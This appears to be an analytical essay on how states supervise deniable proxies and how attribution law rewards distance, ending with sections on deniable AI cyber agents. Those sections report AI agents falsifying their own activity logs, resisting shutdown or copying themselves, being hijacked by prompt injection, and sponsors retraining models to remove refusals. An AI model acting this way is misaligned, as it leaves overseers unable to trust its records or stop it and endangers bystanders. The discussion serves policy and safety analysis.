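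A state can have several of these motives at once, but they affect supervision differently. A sponsor that wants a cheap proxy will also save on inspectors. A sponsor that lacks the skills may not understand the work well enough to check it, and one that lacks local knowledge has no good way to tell whether reports from the field are true. All three would probably accept more supervision if it were free. Only a sponsor worried about leaving evidence would turn down free supervision, so that refusal is the sign to look for, and it can't be found in statistics on who uses proxies.

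### Why an implausible denial can still be useful

Cormac and Aldrich make a more basic objection, that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". American denials over the Bay of Pigs, Laos and Angola convinced few people. As the archives of the former Soviet bloc open, historians are finding that Soviet intelligence knew about many supposedly secret Western operations. Cormac and Aldrich accept that some operations have never come to light because the denial worked, so their sample leans towards failures. Their case is strongest for paramilitary operations, since a small army is harder to hide than a bribe to a newspaper editor.

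A denial can be useful even if hardly anyone believes it, as Russia's denials about Wagner may have been. So a sponsor might still weaken its supervision to protect one.

Deniability can give a rival an excuse not to escalate. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American officials found out but kept quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. Cormac and Aldrich cite Austin Carson, a political scientist who studied that war, for the idea that half-secret violence can prevent escalation. Both governments know what is happening, but as long as neither admits it, neither has to respond to domestic demands for escalation.

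A weak denial can also help governments that give the sponsor aid. Carey and colleagues point out that a democracy faces criticism at home when it aids a repressive government. If militias did the killing, the donor can say that the government does not fully control them. The donor wants to keep giving aid, so it has good reason to accept a poor excuse.

Sometimes the sponsor wants the target to know who is behind an operation. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations in the 1950s, explained the campaign against Indonesia's president by saying it was time to hold "Sukarno's feet to the fire". Such pressure works best if the target can guess where it comes from. Exposure may even help leaders at home. Cormac and Aldrich report that President Kennedy's approval rating reached 82 percent after the Bay of Pigs. They attribute this to his looking like a man of action, although voters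 often rally behind a president in a crisis.

These uses give the sponsor different reasons to care about records. In the Korean example, the important thing was to avoid an official admission, so Moscow could have kept detailed flight logs and supervised its pilots as closely as it liked, provided the logs stayed in Moscow. The donor's excuse depends on the claim that the government can't control its militia, which a single written order could disprove. Cormac and Aldrich think leaders want deniability at the top so that they can escape constitutional accountability for risky operations. That kind of deniability depends mainly on the leader's own records.

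Implausible deniability weakens the argument for loose supervision only in some cases. The argument is weakest when both governments know the denial is false but pretend to accept it, and strongest when the sponsor's excuse is that it was not in charge.

### How people respond to an attack by a proxy

Survey experiments can test whether using a proxy protects the sponsor at all. In *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, Williamson (2023) asked Americans in three surveys about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When a proxy carried out the attack, people blamed the foreign government slightly less and were less willing to sanction its senior leaders, but they were just as willing to support more forceful American responses.

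*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read that an attacker had crossed the border into Somalia and that four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians were casualties. The attacker was either the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber. Cadets then chose a response from a list that ranged from doing nothing, through sanctions and cyber operations, to an armed attack on the state responsible.

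In the version of the story where the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. In the version where an Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7 percent did, even though 71 percent of the cadets who read it thought the group had strong ties to Iran. When the story named no sponsor, 58 percent guessed that the group had one, but only 8 percent wanted to retaliate against the sponsor, compared with 72 percent who wanted to retaliate against the group.

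This result and Williamson's can both be true, though they may seem to conflict. In every version of the cadets' story, a majority wanted some military response, but the target changed. If Williamson's respondents were thinking about force in general, they could have wanted just as much of it while being content to aim it at the proxy.

Sukin and Hedgecock also report that cadets escalated more often after deniable attacks, with 40.7 percent doing so after a cyber attack and 5.0 percent after an armed one. By escalation they mean crossing a line, such as answering a cyber attack with an armed one or a proxy's attack with an attack on its sponsor. Part of the gap comes from the list of responses the cadets were given. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the list had nothing above an armed attack on Iran. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the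 problem and compare the answers with random choice. After a cyber attack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected from random choice. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent did, compared with an expected 29 percent. So the effect is real, but smaller than the gap between 40.7 and 5.0 percent suggests.

It's less clear that deniability caused any of this, since nobody in the scenario denies anything. The cadets may have targeted the insurgents because the insurgents did the shooting, and Sukin and Hedgecock find that the milder responses came mainly from a preference for responding in kind. The cadets' explanations were mostly about proportion and avoiding a bigger war. Answers like the one that said of Iran's backing "we cannot necessarily prove this" were relatively rare. The cadets were also trainees responding to a single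 scenario, and earlier research suggests that cadets are more hawkish than civilians.

The cadets learned from the story that Iran sponsored the group, but not whether Iran gave it orders or let it do as it pleased. Iran got its protection just from having someone else carry out the attack. If real governments react the same way, a sponsor could supervise its proxy closely and lose little of that protection, at least until somebody proved that the sponsor had ordered the attack.

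### Evidence about supervision itself

Research on militias has the same ambiguity as the Wagner case. *Regulating Militias* (2015), an article on civil wars, notes that governments may be unable to control their militias, or may choose not to so that the militias do the most brutal work.

The database that Carey and colleagues used cannot separate the two, because it records only whether a tie existed and whether the government acknowledged it. A militia whose commander took daily orders from a minister would count the same as one that nobody had contacted for a year. Some of their own examples suggest close control. The government of Sudan denied controlling the Janjaweed militias in Darfur, but the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court alleged that they all reported to the president and obeyed him. Serbia's government denied responsibility for a militia called Arkan's Tigers,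 although the Washington Post reported at the time that President Slobodan Milošević's control over it was tight. If those accounts are right, both governments combined denial with firm command. (Carey and colleagues cite the acquittal of two Serbian security officials as a sign that denial worked. It worked less well in the end, since appeals judges ordered a retrial and another court convicted both men in 2021.)

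Research on rebels bears a little more directly on control. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, argue that foreign money makes rebels more likely to abuse civilians because they need less support from the local population. They expect less abuse when the sponsor is a democracy with a strong human rights lobby, since it should care more about atrocities, and more when a group has several sponsors, since each should find it harder to restrain the group. Using data on foreign support and violence against civilians, they found that the sponsor's characteristics influenced how the rebels behaved.

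That result supports a later step in the chain, from weak supervision to unwanted behaviour, since it suggests that a sponsor's preferences can influence how fighters behave in the field. But the study doesn't measure supervision. A sponsor whose rebels massacre villagers may have failed to watch them, or may have watched them and not cared. Democracies may also choose better-behaved groups in the first place. And the study compares types of sponsor, whereas a test of deniability would need to compare secret sponsorship with open sponsorship.

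Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps's *Agents of Destruction?* (2010) applies principal-agent analysis to states that sponsor terrorism. This is the right framework for the problem. It can explain why a sponsor might give up control to distance itself from a group, but it can't establish how many sponsors do this or how much control they give up.

There is solid statistical evidence that some governments use informal forces partly to escape blame. The evidence that they then supervise those forces less because they want to deny involvement is weaker, and rests mainly on cases like the Castro plots and Iran-Contra. A proper test would take secret and open programmes of similar size and difficulty run by the same agency, and compare how often the agency inspected them, how much it wrote down about them, and how often it stopped them.

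A rough comparison of this kind is possible within one American administration. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2024) describes the CIA operation that overthrew President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. According to the standard accounts it summarises, the wish to hide the American role led to "tight operational controls", because a careless subordinate could expose that role. Washington so obviously wanted Arbenz gone that the planners also expected many people in Latin America to blame the United States even without direct evidence, so keeping few written records could not have prevented the blame.

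Eisenhower was president and Allen Dulles ran the CIA both during the 1954 coup in Guatemala and in 1960, when the order to kill Lumumba became so muddled that nobody could later trace it. Washington wanted to be able to deny both operations, so deniability alone can't explain why officials controlled the coup tightly and left the authority for the assassination plot vague. One likely reason is that a coup with a radio station, aircraft and a rebel force needs far more coordination than a poisoning, which needs only a few people. Another is that an order to murder someone is far more dangerous for a president to have on file than a plan to overthrow a government.

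## Does the law reward a state for keeping its distance?

Keeping its distance from a proxy may protect a state legally as well as make its denials believable. Under international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private people do. It is responsible for a proxy's actions only if the link between them is close enough, and judges usually measure closeness by how much the state controlled the proxy. Looser control could therefore reduce a state's liability, even after its role becomes public.

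The standard rules are in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A break-in at a ministry may therefore not count as a state's own act, even if everyone knows that the state paid the gang responsible.

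### The contras and "effective control"

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. In 1986 the judges accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. It had also supplied intelligence on Nicaraguan troop movements, and its advisers had at least worked closely with the contras in planning some operations. Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the force, said in an affidavit that the CIA had told the fighters in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 to destroy them. Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries under American command, and that their murders, kidnappings and torture were therefore American acts.

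In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that even a decisive American role in paying and arming the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole operation did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place, because the contras could have committed them on their own.

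The law rewards distance because the judges did not treat a sponsor's unused power over its proxy as control. For at least some of the war, the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American support. The judges accepted that this dependence gave Washington the potential to control them, but required proof that Washington had used it and found the evidence insufficient. So a sponsor that could stop abuses by threatening to cut off supplies, but never makes the threat, is in a better legal position than one that directs every raid.

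The CIA kept closer control when it mined Nicaragua's harbours in early 1984. The people who laid the mines were in its pay or acting on its instructions, and American agents supervised them. The court treated the mining as an act of the United States itself, though the same judgment did not hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contras, whom it had directed loosely.

Washington was still liable for its own conduct towards Nicaragua. The court found that arming and training the contras broke the ban on the use of force. It also held that the United States had encouraged violations of the laws of war by supplying the contras with a manual on psychological warfare. The CIA gave them the manual in 1983, and it advised them to "neutralize" judges and officials and to hire professional criminals for some jobs. CIA officials told Congress that they had meant it to moderate the rebels'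 behaviour. A congressional committee concluded that the manual had been "written, edited, distributed and used without adequate supervision", and that hardly anyone except its author had paid attention to it. A careful reading at CIA headquarters could have prevented the court's finding on the manual. Loose supervision therefore protected Washington from liability for what the contras did, but made it liable for what its own staff gave the contras.

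The court announced its test after the events, so the case does not show that anyone kept their distance for legal reasons. The judgment also had few consequences for the United States, which refused to take part in the main hearings and later blocked enforcement in the UN Security Council.

### The looser test and the Bosnian war

In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a less demanding test. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it had to decide whether the Bosnian war was an international conflict, which depended on whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The appeals judges held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state had to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, as well as pay and equip it, but did not have to direct each operation. To avoid meeting this test, a sponsor has to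 stay out of the planning as well as withhold specific orders.

The International Court of Justice refused to use the overall control test for state responsibility in Bosnia v. Serbia in 2007. The case concerned the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but the judges found no proof that it had instructed or effectively controlled the killers, so they did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. They thought the overall control test stretched a state's responsibility too far beyond its own conduct. *La atribución de responsabilidad internacional a un Estado* defends this view, arguing that states should be accountable only for conduct closely enough linked to them to count as their own.

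This principle is reasonable, and the reward for distance is a side effect of it. If courts held weapons suppliers responsible for every crime committed with their weapons, allies would be liable for wars they did not run. The International Law Commission similarly grades responsibility when one state helps another. According to its commentary, a state that assists is responsible only to the extent of its assistance, while a state that directs and controls the other is responsible for the act itself.

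Article 8 of the 2001 Articles makes a state responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Chatham House, a London research institute, concluded in a 2026 study of Russia's cyber proxies that a state does not meet this threshold merely by suggesting targets, giving money, tolerating a group or gently encouraging it from a distance. In wartime, lawyers generally accept the looser "overall control" test, but funding or equipping a group is still not enough by itself. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting an act as its own. President Putin's remark in 2017 that patriotic hackers might have interfered in American elections probably did not amount to adoption.

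Bringing a proxy under formal command makes its actions easier to attribute to the state. Chatham House reports that Russia's defence ministry has directly overseen many of Wagner's former operations in Africa since Prigozhin's death in 2023. Russia accepted that legal risk, presumably because after the mutiny it cared more about controlling Wagner's fighters than about avoiding liability.

### An AI agent run by the state's own service

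Suppose a military intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy files from a rival's defence ministry. Its instructions are to touch nothing else, but it shuts down a hospital's network on the way. If a human officer had done this against orders, the state would be responsible. Under Article 4 the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, and under Article 7 this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

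These rules cover the agent only if its acts count as the service's own. They should, because an AI agent is best understood as an instrument of whoever runs it. It has no legal personality, so it cannot bear responsibility. It also doesn't fit the role of a proxy under Article 8, which refers to "a person or group of persons". If a navy releases drifting mines and one sinks a ship, the navy can't deny responsibility by arguing that no sailor chose that ship.

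*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that when a state's own organ uses the system, Article 4 applies regardless of what carried out the individual action. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) adds that applying Article 8 here would be a mistake, because the victim would then have to meet the strict Nicaragua test. Largely the same team wrote both papers, so their agreement adds little support, but the argument follows from the ordinary rules.

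An AI agent chooses its steps and a mine doesn't, but officers also make choices, and the state answers for them under Article 7 even when they disobey. It would be odd if replacing a disobedient officer with disobedient software freed the state of responsibility. The case is harder if a rival takes over the agent by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, because the service may then no longer be running it in any meaningful sense.

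Several scholars do see a gap when AI acts unforeseeably. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Europe paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), accepts that states remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy. But it argues that responsibility becomes much harder to determine, and accountability much harder to enforce, if a system picks its own targets or escalates beyond its original limits. This is mainly a problem of evidence. Under Article 4 the victim has to prove who launched the agent, which may be difficult, but does not have to prove what orders the agent had. A state therefore can't escape attribution by giving its own agent vague orders.

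The gap is wider for individuals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, 2026) argues that autonomous AI can break the link between control and responsibility on which the regulation of professions and businesses depends. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) finds a similar break in the laws of war. A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one causal step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.

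A hacker who gives a group of AI agents a broad goal and then leaves meets neither condition, according to Saito and colleagues. The agents make the harmful decisions later, and there is no other human involved whose conduct the law could classify. The hacker's legal position would resemble that of someone who builds weapons, and the enemy could not lawfully target him. Saito and colleagues think the answer should depend on how much the person fixed in advance, but current technical standards for AI do not require anyone to log this.

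Commanders may also benefit from not knowing what their subordinates do. A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent war crimes by subordinates. Malik and colleagues point out that in the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges required that the commander actually had information that put him on notice, not just knowledge of a general risk. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, because it also covers military commanders who "should have known". Both rules were written for human subordinates, and it isn't clear how they would apply to software. But if a court followed Blaškić, an officer who received no reports from an AI agent would be safer from liability than one who read its logs. The state would be responsible for its own agent either way, so the law gives it no reason to keep its distance, though it may give the officer in charge one.

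Attribution also doesn't settle whether the state broke a rule, because some rules require intent. Genocide does, and lawyers disagree about whether unlawful intervention in another state's affairs does. A state could admit that the hospital shutdown was its act but argue that an accident did not breach a rule requiring intent. Records of clear instructions and a prompt attempt to stop the agent would help its case.

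Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that would strengthen this incentive. They score a state's control over a system from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understands and predicts the system, whether it can override it, whether it has time to intervene, and whether it can audit it afterwards. The ability to override has the largest weight, 30 percent. The state could escape responsibility only if its score was above a threshold and the harm came from an act outside the system's programmed limits. With the values they chose, the threshold is 0.28 plus 0.7 times the probability that the target is civilian. If the target is certain to be civilian, the threshold is 0.98, so the state would be responsible even with their hypothetical well-run system, which scores 0.91.

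The numbers are illustrative, and no court has adopted them. The draft is also muddled, because its main rule covers only harm within the authorised limits, while its exception is for harm outside them. A state could argue that the rule never covered acts outside the limits, which would make it weaker than Article 7. But the basic idea is the reverse of the Nicaragua test. A state would have to prove that it had controlled the system well, and one that kept no logs would score zero for audit.

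### An agent run by a contractor

If the service hires a company to run the agent, attributing the agent's acts to the state means showing that the company answers to the state under a contract and that the agent is the company's instrument. AI changes little about the link between the state and the company. Chatham House gives the example of a state that contracts a cybersecurity company to install malware on a computer, which would fall under Article 8. The break-in is still the state's act if the company uses an AI agent.

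The answer is less clear when the agent does something else. Under Article 7, the state answers for a company with official powers even when the company exceeds its instructions. Article 5, which Maddocks quotes in the Virginia Journal of International Law, defines such bodies as those "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority". But a company hired for a deniable operation is unlikely to have a public legal mandate, so the victim would usually have to rely on Article 8.

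Under Article 8, the state must have instructed, directed or controlled the specific operation, and the harmful conduct must have been an integral part of it. Conduct that was only incidentally connected to the operation and escaped the state's control is not attributed to the state. A control incident could fit that description well. In the hospital example, the victim would argue that the agent shut down the network in order to reach the ministry, and the state would argue that the company had lost control of its software. The outcome might depend on whether the service was watching the agent live and could stop it. If so, the claim that the agent had escaped would be weak. A service that paid for the files and asked nothing about the method would have a better defence.

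A vague order could make it easier or harder to hold the state responsible. If the state told the company to "weaken the energy sector", almost anything the agent did to a power company would be part of the mission. But in the Bosnia case, the judges required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, and an order this broad might not meet that requirement. The uncertainty matters because Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest that contractors and other commercial firms may be among the first to use offensive AI agents.

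### A tool passed to hackers who act as they please

A state has the strongest incentive to keep its distance when it gives an AI agent to outside hackers and lets them choose what to do with it. This is close to arming the contras. The hackers run the agent, so it is their instrument, and the state has only equipped them. The state may be held responsible for supplying the agent, as the United States was for arming the contras, but usually not for each hospital or bank the hackers attack.

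The comparison with rifles is imperfect because a capable agent can also find targets and plan an attack. If the state had fixed the targets in advance, the agent would be carrying out the state's plan, and the hackers would be doing little more than switching it on. It would be sensible for the state to keep a way to monitor the agent or shut it down remotely, but this would give the victim better evidence of effective control. From a purely legal point of view, the state would do better to hand over a self-hosted copy and keep no connection to it.

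The liability a state avoids this way has so far been mostly theoretical. Chatham House reports that no state has explicitly connected a public accusation about a cyber operation to a violation of international law, and that no international court has heard a dispute between states over such an operation. Governments still assess legality privately, partly because attribution can entitle the victim to countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful. The law therefore gives a state some reason to keep its distance from outside hackers, but probably a weaker one than the fear of embarrassment or retaliation.

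Private law has a similar problem. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts, the legal scholar Noam Kolt warns that a company's liability for an AI agent may depend on how much the company controls it, so the company could avoid liability by not controlling it. He would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it.

### The duty of due diligence

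International law has a rough equivalent of Kolt's solution. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. It can break this duty by doing nothing, even if the harmful act is not attributable to it. A state that gives hackers an AI agent and lets them operate from its capital could therefore be responsible for failing to stop them.

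The Bosnia judgment shows how a duty of this kind can count against a state that keeps its distance. The court found that Serbia was not responsible for the genocide but had broken its separate duty to prevent it, because Serbia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serbs and had not tried to use it. That unused influence had counted for little when the judges considered attribution. Even so, the court awarded no compensation. The duty also came from the Genocide Convention, and no comparable treaty covers ordinary hacking.

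For cyber operations, governments agreed in a nonbinding 2015 UN report that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts, and must not use proxies to commit them. Chatham House finds that most states with a published position consider due diligence a legal obligation in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it is customary law. States have firmer duties in war. They must not encourage hackers to break the laws of war, and Russia and Ukraine must both make those laws known to hackers who fight for them.

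Even where the duty applies, it requires only reasonable effort, not success. Because it focuses on territory, it works better against hackers who live in the state that helps them than against an AI agent on rented servers in several countries, whose governments may not know it is there. Enforcement is weak too. France and Switzerland say that a breach can justify countermeasures, but Russia has shown no sign of investigating much of the cybercrime that comes from its territory. Chatham House expects the duty to have little practical effect on Russia's use of proxies.

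States also disagree about how much a government has to know before the duty begins. A government is safer not looking if judges require actual knowledge, but ignorance is a poor defence if it is enough that the government should have known. An early case on this duty shows why a cautious government might still prefer not to look. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn them. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the judges inferred that it must have known about them, partly because it had kept a close watch on that stretch of sea.

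## Which parts of supervision would a deniable AI operation give up?

A state is legally responsible for an agent that its own service runs, whether or not anyone supervises it. If the state still limits its contact with the agent, it probably does so mainly because it fears exposure. That fear affects some parts of supervision much more than others, and its effect depends heavily on whether the agent runs on the state's own computers or inside a rival's network.

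The most direct forecast comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In March 2026 it published a study of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which its researchers summarised in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. These AI systems would run a whole hacking campaign without human help, at a level that would otherwise require about ten experienced hackers, several months and up to $1 million. Because sponsors want plausible deniability and stealth, IAPS expects them to deploy such agents without lasting contact with the agents' operators. That would rule out most of the usual ways to monitor an AI system in use, such as having a person approve each important step.

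This is a forecast, and IAPS did not observe any state making this choice. It also thought that such agents did not exist yet. It estimated that they would arrive roughly between late 2028 and mid-2030, by extrapolating from the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete half the time. The earlier date assumes that this length doubles about every seven months. METR, the research group whose measurements IAPS used for that date, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). At that pace, the same calculation gives early 2027. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, they judge that fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated adversaries are not yet possible, because agents lose track of what they are doing during long operations. However, some of their evidence comes from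 models that newer ones have since surpassed.

The forecast also combines two motives for cutting contact with an agent, avoiding detection and preserving deniability. If the main motive is to keep defenders from finding and removing the agent, a state would cut contact even if it planned to take credit afterwards, much as a submarine keeps radio silence in a declared war. Comparing deniable operations with similar ones that a state openly acknowledged could separate the two motives, but nobody has yet done this for AI agents.

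### Contact with the agent

A sponsor that stays in contact can learn what the agent has done, correct misunderstandings and tell it when circumstances change. Suppose an agent copying files from a rival's defence ministry finds that the ministry shares a server with a hospital. If the agent can reach its sponsor, it can ask whether to go on. Otherwise it has to decide for itself, without knowing whether the two governments began peace talks that morning.

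Defenders can notice and possibly trace any message to or from an agent inside the rival's network. IAPS points out that even occasional help from operators, such as restoring an agent after defenders have shut it down, makes the sponsor easier to identify. A sponsor might therefore give an agent more autonomy than it would like.

States have managed the risk of contact for decades. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that they already maintain "deniable networks" for distributing attacks and commanding them. Human hackers mostly have to stay in contact with a computer they have broken into, since little happens there unless they send commands. Using an AI agent makes this contact no more dangerous than before, but it does make it optional, as contact with a militia always was.

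A sponsor that gives up contact to protect its deniability also leaves the agent to judge which actions might expose the sponsor. Dotterrer and colleagues say that no current benchmark measures whether agents can weigh a result against the risk of attribution.

The sponsor may also fail to notice if a rival takes over the agent. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers got past 12 recently published defences against such attacks, with success rates above 90 percent. IAPS lists three ways to lose control of an agent. An adversary can take it over, it can pursue the wrong goal, or a group of agents can interact in ways nobody predicted. An operator who could watch the agents would have some chance of noticing any of these.

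Influence operations are different because an agent that writes posts for fake accounts can run on the sponsor's own computers, and the sponsor can read the posts like anyone else. The rival may still trace the accounts to the sponsor, but having an official check each draft before the agent publishes it adds little evidence that the rival could find.

### Records

AI agents usually produce records as they work, because the software around the model keeps the instructions, commands and results, whereas a human proxy's work is recorded only if somebody writes it down. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how companies run agents in the cloud, on platforms with built-in audit trails, approval steps and detection of unusual behaviour. Some providers let business customers switch off logging of the model's inputs and outputs.

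When an AI operation has thin records, it is therefore usually because someone made a decision, such as to turn off the log, delete it or build a system without one. An investigator who finds an empty log can ask who turned off a standard feature, whereas it is hard to prove that an official deliberately avoided taking notes at a meeting.

The exception is again an agent inside a rival's network. The rival might find a log stored there, and sending it to the sponsor requires contact. The sponsor may therefore have poor records simply because of where the agent works.

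Logging and monitoring are also separate tasks. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats them as separate duties for high-risk systems. One article requires that these systems can record events automatically, and another requires that people can effectively oversee them. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't bind an intelligence service, but the distinction still applies there. If nobody reads an agent's million lines of log until after the hospital shuts down, the sponsor has recorded the agent's actions without monitoring them.

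The log's contents matter as much as its length. The same source quotes a security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit. For certain critical actions, the standard calls for a log of who approved the action, when, with what settings and with what result. A leader who wants deniability at the top would probably most like to leave out the approver's name. A service could store every command the agent ran and still omit that name. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that records cannot establish a finding if they lack the content it depends on. A log of commands alone might show how the agent shut down the hospital but not whether anybody had authorised it to.

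A log on a sealed government computer, like a signed order in a safe, harms deniability abroad only if it leaks. But an inspector or the next government may still read it, so a leader who worries about an inquiry has a reason to keep poor records even if the rival could never see them.

Logs can also be wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs. A log that the agent can edit is about as reliable as a militia's report on its own conduct. Saito and colleagues add that proving a log has not been tampered with requires cryptographic guarantees that current logging systems do not provide. A sponsor can therefore claim that a leaked log is forged, which makes records slightly safer to keep.

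### Monitoring by the developer

A developer that hosts the model can notice an agent attacking a hospital and cut the operation off. In 2025, Anthropic closed accounts after it detected a hacking campaign that it linked to the Chinese state. The developer is enforcing its own rules rather than the sponsor's, so this isn't strictly supervision.

IAPS expects sophisticated operators to prefer self-hosted models so that they don't depend on a provider. They would then lose the provider's supervision, and the provider is the only observer with no stake in the operation's success.

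How much they lose depends on how closely developers watch. Saito and colleagues say that cloud platforms could record how much of an operation a user had fixed in advance and how much the agent had decided. Such records would be useful evidence about who was responsible, and no outsider could collect them from an agent running on someone's own hardware. But platforms have little reason to keep them. The records have no commercial value, no existing rules require them, and they could expose the company to liability if a customer turned out to be hostile.

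Self-hosting can help a sponsor that wants to supervise its agent well. A sponsor that holds the model's weights can test the exact copy it will use, prevent unexpected updates and record everything. It also has no intermediary between itself and the agent, whereas the CIA in Afghanistan had to rely on Pakistan's intelligence service to learn who received its weapons. However, self-hosting removes an outside check on sponsors that don't want good supervision.

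The sponsor also becomes responsible for the model's restraint. Commercial developers train their models to refuse many hacking requests, so the sponsor would probably have to retrain a downloaded model before using it. Retraining might also weaken tendencies the sponsor wants to keep, such as checking before deleting something. The sponsor would have to detect this through its own tests, without help from the developer's staff or reports from millions of other users.

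Some states may accept a developer's monitoring because they need its model. IAPS notes that operators may still depend on a provider, perhaps only for the hardest tasks, if the models they can download are not good enough. A government with a leading AI company at home could instead pay the company to install a model on government computers. The company would then know who the customer is but not what each agent is doing.

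### Testing and review

The less a sponsor can watch an agent in use, the more it has to rely on tests beforehand. IAPS therefore sets a much higher standard for testing agents that will have little contact with their operators. Testing is also one of the easiest parts of supervision to keep in a deniable operation, because the sponsor can run tests at home on a copy of the target's network without creating a new link to the rival.

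However, tests can't fully replace contact. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind established methods, all of which AI agents weaken. For example, testers normally assume that the system they tested is the one soldiers will use. An agent that remembers its earlier work may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has changed its software.

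They conclude that some of the necessary evidence can only come from the agent in use, so commanders have to keep reconsidering whether to use it. They suggest setting conditions under which test results expire. Their subject is battlefield command, but the argument is stronger for an agent that cannot report back. Its sponsor would never get the later evidence and would be relying on tests of an agent that may have changed since.

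Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are still possible, for instance that an agent will stay within a defined mission. A sponsor could therefore respond to the loss of contact by giving the agent a smaller job. That would protect the hospital better than a general test of good behaviour, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

Secrecy can also mean that fewer people review the plan. A good review might need an AI specialist, a lawyer and somebody who knows how the target country's hospitals connect to the internet. Each needs clearance and is another possible witness. In the human cases, officials kept the Iran arms findings in one envelope, and Harvey left the Castro plot out of his reports because he thought the committee was too large. There is no public evidence that services review AI agents with so few people. Intelligence agencies run secret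 programmes with thousands of cleared staff, so a small review group would be partly a choice.

Outsiders have few ways to check on such an operation. A treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether new weapons are legal, but Malik and colleagues say that no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Some reviews may exist, since states don't have to publish them. Malik and colleagues also compared six oversight bodies in democracies and found that the laws giving them access to secret material often exclude ongoing operations. They judge that at most one of the six could lawfully be notified of a particular deployment within 72 hours of its approval.

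Officials running an AI operation may have no special procedure to avoid. Dotterrer and colleagues report that recent US executive orders encouraged the use of AI for cybersecurity but created no new policies, laws or authorities for AI in cyber operations. The general rules on covert action still apply, but nobody wrote them with AI agents in mind.

### The power to stop the agent

Just Security argues that decades of hacking between rival states rarely led to serious escalation partly because people could pause, redirect or abort an operation. Many human proxies were harder to stop. In 1961, for example, Washington asked the Dominican dissidents to call off the killing of Trujillo, and they refused.

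An agent running on the state's own computers should be easier to stop than any militia, because the operator can cut its power or network connection. A shutdown might still fail, since IAPS cites experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down, and an agent skilled at hacking might copy itself elsewhere.

Ordering an agent inside a rival's network to stop requires contact with it, which could expose the sponsor. The sponsor will most want to send that order after something has gone wrong, when defenders are also most likely to be looking. A sponsor worried about exposure might therefore hesitate just as the hospital's systems begin to fail.

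The sponsor also has to be able to shut the agent down without giving a rival the same ability. IAPS considers this difficult, because an agent that resists interference well may also resist its owner. It suggests having a second AI system travel with the agent, watch it and end the operation if something looks wrong. It wants this monitor to stop the agent in doubtful cases, even if some missions fail as a result. IAPS admits that this would be weaker than similar arrangements designed by AI safety researchers, because no person would make the final check. A sponsor that cares mostly about success would also be tempted to make the monitor more tolerant.

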